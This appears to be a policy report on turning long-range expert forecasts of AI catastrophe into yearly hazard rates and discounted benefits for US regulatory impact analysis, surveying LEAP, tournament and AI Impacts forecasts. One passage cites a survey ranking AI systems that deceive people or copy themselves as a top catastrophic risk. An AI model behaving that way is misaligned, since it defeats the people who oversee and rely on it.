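# Turning Long-Range Forecasts of AI Catastrophe into Yearly Risk Rates for Regulatory Analysis

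## Why a regulatory analysis needs a risk for each year

Forecasts of AI catastrophe usually give one probability for the whole period up to a distant date. For example, a survey might ask researchers or professional forecasters how likely AI is to cause deaths, or a loss of human control, on a vast scale before 2100, and a respondent might answer 10% without dividing that risk among the years. Before a United States agency issues a major rule, it estimates the rule's costs and benefits for each year of a period it chooses and converts them into today's dollars. The benefits of a rule against AI catastrophe depend on how likely the catastrophe would be without the rule, so the agency needs a probability for each year.

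A 10% risk of AI catastrophe by 2100 is consistent with infinitely many sets of yearly risks. Most of the risk could fall in the next ten years, or nearly all of it could fall after 2050. An analyst who picks one set is making an assumption about timing, and the rule's estimated benefits depend heavily on that assumption.

### What the analysis adds up

A regulatory impact analysis estimates the costs and benefits of a rule that a US agency proposes. Executive Order 12866 of 1993 and Circular A-4, the Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) guidance on methods, require agencies to write one. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), which is part of OMB, reviews it. OIRA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2011), which answers common questions, cites another order, from President Obama, that directs agencies to quantify future as well as present benefits with the best available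 techniques.

"Economically significant" rules face the strictest requirements. OIRA defines these in its list of rules under review as rules that have an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more, or that materially harm a sector, jobs, public health or the like. A rule that delayed the release of leading AI models would probably qualify. Which agency wrote the rule would matter less than it once did. The review used to exclude independent agencies, but OMB's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) extends it to them unless they have an explicit exemption.

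Every figure in the analysis is a difference between the future with the rule and the future without it, which is the baseline. Whittington, in comments on OMB's baseline guidance, prefers the term "dynamic baseline" because a baseline is a forecast of future conditions and an analyst can easily mistake it for a description of the present. For most rules, the forecast differs only modestly from the present. A factory's emissions in ten years, for example, will probably resemble its emissions now. The present is a poor guide for AI because no catastrophe has happened and the systems that might cause one may not exist yet.

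A second difficulty is that the baseline should be the risk without the rule under study, which few surveys measure. A forecaster who answers 10% has normally averaged over everything governments might do, including adopting that rule. If the forecaster thinks the rule has an even chance of coming into force and expects it to halve the risk, then 10% is the average of the risk without the rule and half that risk, so the baseline should be 13.3%.

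Once the agency has a benefit for each year, it reduces each benefit by a fixed percentage for every year of delay and adds up the results to get the present value. This discounting alone would make timing matter, even if the analysis ran to 2100, because averting a catastrophe in 2030 has a much higher present value than averting the same catastrophe in 2090.

### The guidance in force

The current text of Circular A-4 dates from 17 September 2003. OMB replaced it in November 2023 with a revision that lowered the default discount rate to 2% (Febrizio, Hay and Xie, *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, 2025). President Trump then ordered OMB to revoke the revision and reinstate the 2003 text in Executive Order 14192, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (Federal Register, 2025), and OMB did so by memorandum on 12 February 2025. OMB's list of memoranda shows no later one on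 Circular A-4 up to 24 June 2026. A March 2026 memorandum sets new discount rates for a different circular, A-94, and states that they do not apply to regulatory analysis (OMB, 2026).

Under the 2003 text, an agency calculates present values at both 3% and 7%. OIRA's *Accounting Methods under Executive Order 14192* confirms that both are required. The 7% rate represents the return on private capital, and the 3% rate represents how people trade consumption today against consumption later. If a rule has important effects on future generations, the agency may add a calculation at a lower positive rate.

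*Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (Cordes 2026) traces the default discount rate from 10% in OMB's first guidelines to 7% in 1992. Cordes, a peer reviewer of the 2023 draft, thought its proposed 1.7% was too low and too precise, and suggested something like 3%, with 2% and 4 or 5% as alternatives. The Environmental Data and Governance Initiative, which tracks changes to federal websites, reports in *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* that experts think the return to the 2003 text needed peer review under the Regulatory Right-to-Know Act and did not get it. Agencies are applying the old rates anyway. On 30 September 2025, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told users of its air-pollution tool to enter 3% and 7% instead of 2%.

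The choice of discount rate matters a great deal for a risk that may be decades away. The table gives the 2026 value of a $100 benefit that arrives in a later year.

| Discount rate | 2027 | 2036 | 2046 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (revoked 2023 text) | $98 | $82 | $67 | $23 |
| 3% | $97 | $74 | $55 | $11 |
| 7% | $93 | $51 | $26 | $0.67 |

At a 7% discount rate, averting a catastrophe in 2100 is worth less than a hundredth of averting the same one today. OIRA notes that in the analysis of a single rule, the benefits never come substantially before the costs, which is why the discount rate can decide whether the rule passes. A rule on AI catastrophe could be an extreme case, because developers would start paying to comply in the first year, while the benefits would depend on when the danger arose.

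### How long the analysis period is

Circular A-4 does not set how many years an analysis should cover. Under the 2003 text, the period should be long enough to include all the rule's likely important benefits and costs. According to Febrizio and colleagues, the revoked version had agencies start in the year a rule begins to have effects, even if that year is far in the future, and continue at least until they had captured every effect that could influence the decision.

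In practice, the number of years an analysis covers depends on what is being regulated. EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the Additional Reconsideration Standards of Performance* (2026), prepared for its October 2026 proposal on oil and gas sites, covers the 24 years from 2027 to 2050 and discounts the results to 2025. The Department of Energy usually counts thirty years of sales when it sets efficiency standards for appliances. EPA's analysis of its 2024 limits on PFAS chemicals in drinking water covers more than eighty years, because the illnesses at issue can take most of a lifetime to appear. OIRA notes that rules are hard to compare because their analyses often cover different periods. About twenty years is thus a reasonable choice for a fast-moving technology, but an agency that made it would have to defend it, since no law requires that period and these examples do not show it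 to be a standard.

Executive Order 14192 requires an agency that proposes a new regulation to identify ten existing ones for repeal and to offset the new one's costs. OIRA keeps a separate tally of these costs and savings, in which it treats every rule as permanent and discounts at 7%. A cost of $200 million a year then has a present value of $2.9 billion, while a one-time saving of $200 million is worth only $14 million a year. The tally includes only costs and cost savings, so a lower chance of catastrophe would not count. But the order exempts regulations issued with respect to a national security function, and an AI rule might be written to qualify.

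The rule in the calculations that follow is hypothetical, and the present administration may not want such a rule. OIRA's *Introduction to the 2026 Regulatory Plan* promises savings from deregulation. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring developers of the largest AI models to report on their training runs and safety tests, which would not have limited the risk itself. The proposal carried out an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

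### Hazard, survival and the probability of a given year

Statisticians who study when people die or machines fail have standard tools for events that can happen only once, and these tools suit this problem well. Let t be the number of years since the start of 2027.

The hazard rate, h(t), is the rate at which the catastrophe occurs at time t, given that it has not yet occurred. Over a very short interval, the probability of catastrophe is the hazard rate multiplied by the interval's length. The hazard curve is the plot of h(t) against calendar time.

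The cumulative hazard, H(t), is the hazard rate added up from the start to time t. In the notation of calculus it is the area under the hazard curve:

H(t) = ∫₀ᵗ h(u) du

The survival probability, S(t), is the probability that no catastrophe has occurred by time t. It starts at 1. In each short stretch it loses a fraction equal to the hazard rate times the length of the stretch, much as a bank balance shrinks under a continuous charge, and the result is an exponential:

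S(t) = exp(−H(t))

The probability that the catastrophe has occurred by time t is whatever remains:

P(t) = 1 − S(t) = 1 − exp(−H(t))

Inverting the last formula shows that a probability P of catastrophe by some date implies a cumulative hazard of −ln(1 − P) up to that date. A 10% probability by the end of 2100 therefore gives −ln(0.9), or about 0.1054. The forecast fixes this total for the 74 years from the start of 2027, but it doesn't determine how the hazard is spread across those years.

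An agency first wants the window probability, the probability that the catastrophe occurs within the analysis period. For a twenty-year period from the start of 2027, it is 1 − exp(−H(20)). The agency then has to divide that probability among the years, and two quantities are easy to confuse in this step.

One is the probability of catastrophe in year k given that the world has reached year k without one. Call it q(k). The other is the probability, as seen from today, that the catastrophe falls in year k. Call it p(k). To get the second, multiply the first by the probability of reaching the year at all:

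p(k) = S(k − 1) × q(k)

If the risk is 10% in each year that the event has not already happened, the probability that it happens in the first year is 10%. For the second year the probability is 9%, because there is a 10% chance that the event has already happened, and for the third it is 8.1%. These add up to 27.1%, the correct probability for the whole period, whereas adding 10% three times gives 30%, which is too high. The risk for a year can even rise while the probability that the event happens in that year falls. If the risk is 20% in the first year and 24% in the second, the probability that the event happens in the second year is 0.8 × 24%, or 19.2%, which is lower than in the first.

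The hazard rate is a third quantity, closely related to q. It is a rate per year, so it can exceed 1. A constant hazard rate of 0.10 gives a 9.5% probability of catastrophe within a year, and a rate of 2 gives 86%.

These distinctions hardly matter when the risk is small. If the total by 2100 is 10%, survival never drops below 0.9 and q(k) is never more than about 11% larger than p(k), a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in the forecast. But if a forecaster puts the total at 50%, the cumulative hazard is 0.69, and an analyst who read that as a probability would overstate the risk by 19 percentage points.

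### From probabilities to benefits

The benefit of the rule in a given year is the probability that the catastrophe falls in that year, times the share of that probability which the rule removes, times the loss that the catastrophe would cause. The agency discounts each year's amount and adds them up:

B = Σ p(k) × r(k) × L(k) / (1 + d)ᵏ

Here B is the present value of the benefits, p(k) is the baseline probability for year k as seen from today, r(k) is the share of that probability that the rule removes, L(k) is the loss in dollars, and d is the discount rate. The index k runs from 1 for 2027 to 20 for 2046.

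Suppose that the probability of a catastrophe in 2030 is 0.1%, that the rule reduces it by a tenth, and that the loss would be $10 trillion. The expected benefit for that year is $1 billion. Discounted to 2026, it is worth $888 million at a 3% rate and $763 million at 7%. If the same 0.1% applied to 2046 instead, the values would be $554 million and $258 million.

Using r(k) to remove a fixed share of each year's probability is an approximation, because a safety rule is more likely to lower the hazard rate. A world that escapes catastrophe in 2030 because of the rule is still exposed in 2031, so halving the hazard rate in every year reduces the total probability by less than half. A total of 10% falls to 5.1%, a reduction of 4.9 percentage points instead of 5. The gap is wider at higher probabilities, with a total of 50% falling by 20.7 points instead of 25. An agency that works with large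 probabilities should calculate survival with and without the rule, then take the difference in each year's probability of catastrophe.

The size of the loss is also contentious. Hay and Xie (2023), who compare the 2003 text with the 2023 draft, explain that the 2003 text directs agencies to focus on benefits and costs to US citizens and residents and to report effects abroad separately. The main calculation would then count only a small part of the loss from a worldwide catastrophe. An agency unwilling to specify a loss can instead solve the formula for how large the loss would have to be for the rule's benefits to cover its costs.

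### The running example

This report applies every conversion method to the same example. The probability of an AI catastrophe by the end of 2100, as judged at the start of 2027, is 10% if no rule comes into force. The analysis period is 2027 to 2046, and only catastrophes within it count. This excludes any later benefits of the rule, such as safety practices it establishes that developers keep up after 2046. Where a dollar figure is useful, the example assumes that the rule reduces each year's probability by a tenth from the first year on and that a catastrophe causes a loss of $10 trillion. That is roughly the value of a million deaths at $10 million each, the order of magnitude that federal agencies have used for a statistical life. Human extinction would be a far greater loss. Because the percentage reduction and the loss stay the same from year to year, changing either one scales every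 result by the same factor and doesn't affect the comparison between hazard curves.

Extreme cases set the limits on the rule's benefits in this example. If the whole 10% risk fell in 2027, the benefits would be $97 billion at a 3% discount rate and $93 billion at 7%. If it all fell in 2046, they would be $55 billion and $26 billion. If it all fell after 2046, they would be zero. A forecast of only "10% by 2100" is consistent with all of these cases.

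## What the forecasts say about timing

A forecast for a single date doesn't show how the risk is spread over the years before it. Some surveys cover several dates, and each added date narrows the range of possible hazard curves. Surveys also cover different events, from an accident that kills 50 people to the extinction of humanity, so an agency has to check the exact event and deadline before it uses a number.

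### The LEAP panel

The most useful recent forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes it as a monthly survey of computer scientists, economists, technologists and the general public. Its ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, and the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results. One question concerned a catastrophe directly caused by AI in which more than a tenth of the world's population dies within five years. At today's population, that is more than 800 million deaths.

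The panel gave separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or beats the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. If progress is slow, the median expert puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If it is rapid, the figures are 1%, 5% and 10%. The Institute describes the difference as roughly fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the 2030 figures differ by a factor of more than twelve.

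The rapid scenario happens to match the running example's 10% by 2100, and it adds information about timing. About a tenth of the risk falls by the end of 2030, and half falls after 2050, beyond the analysis period. The window probability for 2027 to 2046 must therefore be between about 1% and 5%, whereas 10% by 2100 alone allowed anything from zero to 10%. Where it falls in the narrower range depends on how the analyst draws the hazard curve between 2030 and 2050.

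The date of the event is slightly ambiguous because deaths can accumulate over five years, so a catastrophe might begin well before it meets the 10% threshold. An agency that assigns losses to years would prefer to know when the catastrophe starts.

A bigger problem is that these forecasts probably include the effects of future regulation. Some panelists expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before any catastrophe reached the threshold. In the same wave, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The baseline risk should therefore be somewhat higher than the LEAP figures, but how much higher cannot be determined from the survey.

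LEAP also asked about a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% probability. Superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting tournaments, gave it 70%, and the public gave it 35%. If the event happens, both experts and superforecasters see a 25% chance that it happens by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. Multiplying 62% by 50% gives the experts roughly a 31% chance of such an event by 2035, if they took the condition to mean an event before the end of 2050.

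This risk comes much earlier than the risk of mass death, so an agency shouldn't use the timing of one for the other. The panelists most often expected the smaller event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, and neither requires AI much more capable than today's. The $100 billion threshold is also only a hundredth of the loss in the running example.

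### Surveys with one deadline

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can revise their answers in later rounds. The experts estimated how likely each of 24 kinds of risk was to cause harm of a given severity in the five years to late 2030. "Catastrophic" harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilization, such as a global collapse of democracy.

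The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% probability of catastrophic harm. The highest was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deceiving people, designing weapons or copying themselves.

These figures are far above LEAP's 1% or less by 2030, but the events are very different. A financial loss of $100 billion is enough for the Delphi study's top category, while LEAP's question requires hundreds of millions of deaths. The 18 risks also overlap. For example, a biological weapon built with AI's help could count both as a weapons risk and as a case of dangerous capabilities. An analyst therefore can't combine the risks as if they were independent, which at 10% each would imply an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues caution that the figures summarize expert beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.

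The study's main scenario is useful to an agency because it resembles a regulatory baseline. It assumes companies and governments continue their existing practices and add no new measures specific to AI. The experts also answered for a second scenario, which MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes as one where companies and governments make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to address the risks. In that scenario, the number of risks above 10% fell from 18 to five, although all 24 stayed above 5%. The experts evidently thought safety measures would help, but the comparison covers a package of efforts, so it doesn't isolate the effect of any single rule.

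In February 2026, the organizers of a summit on existential risk asked attendees, who were leaders in AI safety and related fields, to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to make their answers public, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

The question behind that 25% didn't name a cause, so the figure isn't strictly a forecast about AI. In LEAP's rapid scenario, for example, the median expert gave 15% for a catastrophe from any cause and 10% for one from AI. Including "disempowerment" also makes the event much broader than extinction alone. One attendee put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that such a future might not be bad. Most people who attend a summit on existential risk already think the risk is serious, so the sample probably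 leans toward high answers. And because the question had only one deadline, even an accurate 25% wouldn't show how the risk is spread over the years before 2047.

### Earlier surveys and answers without a deadline

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about the same three dates in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October, 169 forecasters discussed their estimates in teams, wrote down their reasons and revised their numbers. Hadshar, in a post written with the Institute, reports the median forecasts for an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. Among the 30 AI experts who answered, the medians were 0.35% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 12% by 2100. Among the 88 superforecasters, they were 0.01%, 0.73% and 2.13%. For extinction by 2100, which the tournament defined as a population below 5,000, the medians were 3% for the experts and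 0.38% for the superforecasters.

The organizers could not wait until 2100 to score the forecasts, so for the later dates they rewarded forecasters for predicting other participants' answers. The top fifth of experts at this task put the risk at 0.5% by 2050 and 3% by 2100. They saw the risk as smaller and later than experts as a whole did. But this group had only five people, and skill at predicting others' answers may have little to do with accuracy about the distant future.

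AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, about 15% of those it contacted. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the survey randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of a question about AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5% for the version that covered the next hundred years, and 5% and 10% for the two versions without a deadline.

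An agency can't turn an answer without a deadline into yearly risks unless it adds an assumption about timing. Suppose a researcher gives a 10% probability that AI ever causes extinction. The cumulative hazard over all future time is then 0.1054, the same total as in the running example. Spreading that total evenly over an infinite future would make the risk in any one year zero, but any constant rate above zero would make catastrophe certain in the long run, which contradicts the 10%. The hazard rate therefore has to fall toward zero eventually, and the answer doesn't indicate when.

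To find the probability by 2100, the analyst would multiply the 10% by the share of the risk that falls before then. Forecasters disagree widely about that share. After the 2022 tournament, the Institute asked participants to assume that AI that can fully substitute for human labor arrives by 2070. Hadshar reports that superforecasters then gave a 1% probability of human extinction by 2100 and 3% by 2200, so they placed at least two thirds of the risk after 2100. Experts gave 6% and 7%, which puts most of the risk before 2100. A 10% risk without a deadline therefore becomes at most 3.3% by 2100 with the superforecasters' timing, but could be as high as 8.6% with the experts' timing.

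A forecast's deadline can account for much of the apparent disagreement about AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people who disagreed strongly about the danger worked together to find out why. The concerned participants gave a median probability of 20% for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the skeptics gave 0.12%. When the question covered the next thousand years and a broader set of severe harms, the medians were 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the skeptics. The broader definition explains part of the convergence, but many skeptics evidently thought serious harm was plausible but far off.

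### Statements by laboratory researchers

In September 2026, two researchers at the AI company Anthropic made statements about a much shorter period. Jacob Coxon resigned on 8 September and wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" (Zeteo, *The AI Apocalypse?*, 2026), but gave no probability. The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon and wrote, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" (Stanciuc, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026).

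The headline *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon* (Chen, 2026) combines Hubinger's probability with Coxon's deadline, although the article's list of main points gives Hubinger's deadline correctly. The error matters for a regulatory analysis because a 2030 deadline would put the whole risk in the first four years of the analysis period, while Hubinger's decade runs to about September 2036. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Hubinger also considered current risks low, so Hubinger probably expects most of the danger toward the end of those ten years.

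In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026), an engineer who builds AI infrastructure, objects to such numbers altogether. Gold argues that a probability from someone with Hubinger's title sounds like an expert estimate, although nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. The objection also applies to the surveys. AI Impacts accepts that its respondents' forecasts are rough, but argues that any decision about whether to regulate a technology already depends on someone's guess about the future. An agency has to use some number, and a guess from a large sample with a published question is easier to examine than one that officials leave unstated. Because Hubinger's estimate is one person's view and sets only a lower limit, it is best used to test how the results change if the risk is near.

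The table lists the forecasts. The figures are medians, except Hubinger's and those from the Delphi study, which are averages across its panel.

| Source | Date | Respondents | Event | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP Wave 9, slow progress | May–June 2026 | AI experts | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2030; 2050; 2100 | 0.08%; 1%; 2% |
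| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP Wave 9, rapid progress | May–June 2026 | AI experts | Same | 2030; 2050; 2100 | 1%; 5%; 10% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP Wave 9, harm event | May–June 2026 | AI experts | AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | End of 2050 | 62% |
| Saeri and colleagues | Late 2025 | 272 experts | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable intangible harm | Late 2030 | At least 10% for each of 18 risks |
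| Survey of AI safety leaders | February 2026 | 59 summit attendees | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | Before 2100 | 25% |
| Hadshar, 2022 tournament | June–October 2022 | 30 AI experts | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2030; 2050; 2100 | 0.35%; 5%; 12% |
| Hadshar, 2022 tournament | June–October 2022 | 88 superforecasters | Same | 2030; 2050; 2100 | 0.01%; 0.73%; 2.13% |
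| Hadshar, 2022 tournament | June–October 2022 | 29 AI experts | AI reduces the population below 5,000 | 2030; 2050; 2100 | 0.02%; 1.1%; 3% |
| Hadshar, 2022 tournament | June–October 2022 | 88 superforecasters | Same | 2030; 2050; 2100 | 0.0001%; 0.03%; 0.38% |
| AI Impacts | 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers, split among three versions | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 100 years; none | 5%; 5% and 10% |
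| Evan Hubinger, as Stanciuc quotes | September 2026 | One researcher | AI kills all humans | "Within the next decade" | Over 10% |

### How people answer questions about different time spans

Respondents should give a noticeably higher probability for a longer period, unless the extra years carry almost no risk, but many don't. Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner's *Superforecasting* (2015) describes a test in which the psychologist Barbara Mellers asked forecasters how likely the Assad regime in Syria was to fall. Ordinary forecasters gave 40% for three months and 41% for six. If the risk had stayed constant, 40% over three months would have implied 64% over six. Superforecasters gave 15% for three months and 24% for six, close to the 28% that a constant risk would imply.

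The AI Impacts survey may show the same weakness. One of its questions without a deadline had the same 5% median as the question about the next hundred years. The researchers may have thought that AI would cause extinction within a century or not at all, or they may have used 5% as a convenient number for "unlikely but worth worrying about." AI Impacts found that respondents who had thought little about the social effects of very advanced AI also had a median of 5%. It reasonably cites this as evidence that worried researchers did not distort the sample, but the result also fits the idea that many people give the same round number whatever the question.

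The form of the question changes the answers too. A fixed-year question asks how likely something is by a given year, such as 2050. A fixed-probability question asks in which year the chance will reach a given level, such as 50%. A consistent forecaster would produce the same probability curve either way. In AI Impacts' 2016 survey on AI progress, however, respondents gave later forecasts in answer to fixed-year questions. AI Impacts has continued to give each respondent one form or the other, and it reports the differences.

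This complicates the comparison of LEAP's two questions about harm. The panel's forecasts of mass death are for fixed years, but its dates for the smaller event, 2031 for a 25% chance and 2035 for a 50% chance, look like answers to a fixed-probability question. The form of the question could therefore explain part of the gap in timing between the two events, but probably not all of it, because the smaller event has a far lower threshold and should happen sooner on almost any view.

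An agency could try to avoid these problems by asking experts for a yearly risk directly. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in a survey about human-caused epidemics. The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain capabilities. Numbers this small are hard to judge. If an annual risk of 1.5% lasted from 2027 to 2100, the cumulative risk would be 67%, which many people who accept the annual figure might find too high. A survey that asks for yearly risks should show respondents the cumulative risk their answers imply and let them revise.

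Estimates of very small probabilities are especially sensitive to how the question is worded. When researchers asked members of the public about existential risk, the median answer was 5% in one version of the question and about 1 in 15 million in the other. The versions differed in the example probabilities they showed and in whether they asked for a percentage or for odds. Experts' answers may vary less with wording, but the near-term forecasts that matter most to an agency involve very small probabilities, which people find hard to judge. The superforecasters, for example, gave extinction by 2030 a probability of 0.0001%.

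The next table divides each group's medians for 2030 and 2050 by its median for 2100 to estimate roughly what share of the risk through 2100 comes by each date.

| Forecast | Share by 2030 | Share by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, slow progress | 4% | 50% |
| LEAP experts, rapid progress | 10% | 50% |
| 2022 experts, over 10% of people die | 3% | 42% |
| 2022 superforecasters, over 10% of people die | 0.5% | 34% |
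| 2022 experts, extinction | 0.7% | 37% |
| 2022 superforecasters, extinction | 0.03% | 8% |

The shares are approximate because the medians for 2050 and 2100 may come from different people. In five of the six forecasts, between a third and a half of the century's risk falls before the end of 2050, although their totals for 2100 range from 2% to 12%. The groups disagree much more about the size of the risk than about how it divides at 2050. The exception is the superforecasters' extinction forecast. Extinction may well require more advanced AI than a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, and so come later, but both medians in this forecast are so small that a slight change in either would greatly change the share.

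The share of the risk that falls before 2030 differs between forecasts by a factor of more than 300. This is the worse problem for an agency because discounting shrinks near-term risk the least.

### Forecasts of AI progress compared with events

Nobody can check a forecast of catastrophe by 2100 yet, but forecasts of AI progress by the same kinds of experts have started to reach their target dates. For LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics problems of which only one had been solved at the time of the survey. Their median estimates were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, so the typical expert expected this to happen in the 2030s.

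The survey closed on 15 September 2025. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) recounts that on 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. As many as 10,000 AI agents had worked on it together. On 6 October, OpenAI released several hundred manuscripts, including work on three other Millennium problems. One was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, and an AI-assisted proof of it followed in November 2026.

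A single surprise can't show that a forecaster is badly calibrated, because events that deserve a 10% probability should still happen one time in ten. Some panelists also gave low figures because they thought the prize rules nearly ruled out the early dates. The rules require at least two years between publication and an award, so nobody could receive the prize for the Navier–Stokes solution before late 2028. A panelist who was forecasting an award could therefore have given a low figure for an early date while expecting a proof much sooner.

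The result does support some panelists' forecasts more than others'. According to LEAP, the top quarter of experts gave at least a 50% chance by 2030, and the bottom quarter gave about 10%. If a solution counts from its publication, the more optimistic experts gave the event at least five times the probability that the bottom quarter did. A reader who had trusted the two groups equally should now put about five-sixths of that trust in the optimists, at least on the pace of AI in mathematics. Several of the optimists had relied on a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind, who expected to solve one of the problems within a year and a half. Another panelist cited the president of the institute that awards the prizes, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious to any of the problems.

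Faster progress probably means earlier risk. If a catastrophe requires AI with certain abilities and those abilities arrive ten years sooner than forecasters expected, some of the risk they placed after 2046 moves into the analysis period. Even the newest survey, LEAP's ninth wave, closed three months before the Navier–Stokes announcement, so its forecasts do not reflect the autumn's results.

It is less clear whether the total risk also rises. Klainerman, a mathematician, argues that solving hard problems does not establish that AI can invent new concepts or sustain its own improvement without people, and he expects people to remain the source of major advances for the foreseeable future. His argument is weaker than it would have been a year earlier, because AI has now solved problems that many people thought required new concepts. Some LEAP panelists who gave low forecasts had said the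 Millennium problems required them. But showing that AI can do something does not establish that it will cause a catastrophe.

Hadshar reports that the arguments in the 2022 tournament centered on whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time, and on whether it would have a plausible way to kill so many people. Proofs in mathematics are strong evidence on the first question but provide little evidence on the second. They also don't show whether developers can control such systems or whether governments will regulate them well, which the tournament's teams also debated.

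Experts and superforecasters still disagreed about the risk of extinction from AI when both assumed that advanced AI would arrive. Among participants who answered the follow-up survey, experts had originally put the risk by 2100 at 2%, about nine times the superforecasters' 0.225%. When both groups assumed that AI able to replace human labor would arrive by 2070, their estimates rose to 6% and 1%, a sixfold difference.

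LEAP's experts expect faster progress to raise the total risk by 2100 from 2% to 10%, because society would have less time to adapt. They put half of the risk before 2050 in both scenarios, so their answers imply that rapid progress mainly increases the risk, and changes its timing only before 2030. On another view, each advance in AI carries its own risk, and faster progress would make the same total risk arrive sooner. The mathematical results of 2026 are consistent with both views. For the running example, these results are a good reason to test curves that put more of the 10% before 2047, but a much weaker reason to raise the 10% itself.

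## Spreading one probability evenly over the years

The simplest way to turn "10% by the end of 2100" into yearly risks is to assume a constant hazard rate. This constant-rate conversion needs only the probability and the number of years it covers. Nuclear regulators and earthquake engineers have long used it, and researchers have applied it to global risks, including the arrival of advanced AI.

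### The conversion

If the hazard rate is h in every year, the cumulative hazard over n years is h × n. Setting this equal to −ln(1 − p), the cumulative hazard for a probability p, gives the rate:

h = −ln(1 − p) / n

In the running example, the rate is 0.1054 / 74, or 0.142% a year. Over the twenty-year analysis period, the cumulative hazard is 0.0285, so the window probability is 1 − exp(−0.0285), or 2.8%. The probability for a single year, as seen from today, falls from 0.142% in 2027 to 0.138% in 2046.

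Many people would simply divide 10% by 74. That gives 0.135% a year and a window probability of 2.7%, which is close enough for most purposes. The shortcut gets worse as the probability rises:

| Probability by end of 2100 | Yearly rate, simple division | Yearly rate, constant hazard | 2027–2046, simple division | 2027–2046, constant hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.135% | 0.142% | 2.7% | 2.8% |
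| 25% | 0.34% | 0.39% | 6.8% | 7.5% |
| 50% | 0.68% | 0.94% | 13.5% | 17.1% |
| 75% | 1.01% | 1.87% | 20.3% | 31.2% |

Dividing a 75% chance of catastrophe by 2100 evenly over the years from 2027 gives 1.01% per year. An analyst who treated that figure as a constant hazard rate would get back only a 53% chance of catastrophe by 2100. The division is consistent if 1.01% is read as each year's probability as seen from today. The hazard rate, which is the probability of catastrophe in a given year if none has happened before, then has to rise from 1.01% in 2027 to 3.9% in 2100, because the chance of reaching each year without a catastrophe keeps shrinking.

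### Moving an older forecast's starting date

A forecast from 2022 covers some years that have already passed without a catastrophe. Before using it, an agency should remove the risk that belonged to those years. Let F(t) be the probability that the forecast gave to a catastrophe within t years of its own starting date. If a years have passed safely and the deadline falls b years after the start, the probability for the time that remains is:

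(F(b) − F(a)) / (1 − F(a))

The numerator is the risk that still lies ahead. Dividing by the denominator scales it up, because the futures in which the catastrophe came early are no longer possible. The US Geological Survey (USGS) uses the same formula, written in terms of survival, in its 2002 forecast for the San Francisco Bay region, *Calculating Earthquake Probabilities for the SFBR*.

The experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament gave a 12% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by the end of 2100. Over the 78 years from the start of 2023, that is equivalent to a constant rate of 0.164% a year. By the end of 2026, four years have passed, so F(a) is 0.65% and the updated probability is 11.4%. The yearly rate stays at 0.164%, and only the number of remaining years changes. An analyst who spread the full 12% over the remaining 74 years without updating it would get 0.173%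 a year, about 5% too high.

The updated probability depends on the shape of the curve because F(a) does. The same experts put the risk at 0.35% by the end of 2030, so their figure for the years before 2027 can't be higher than that. With their timing, the updated probability is between 11.7% and 12%. Under the constant rate, the first four years carried nearly twice the risk that the experts gave to the first eight.

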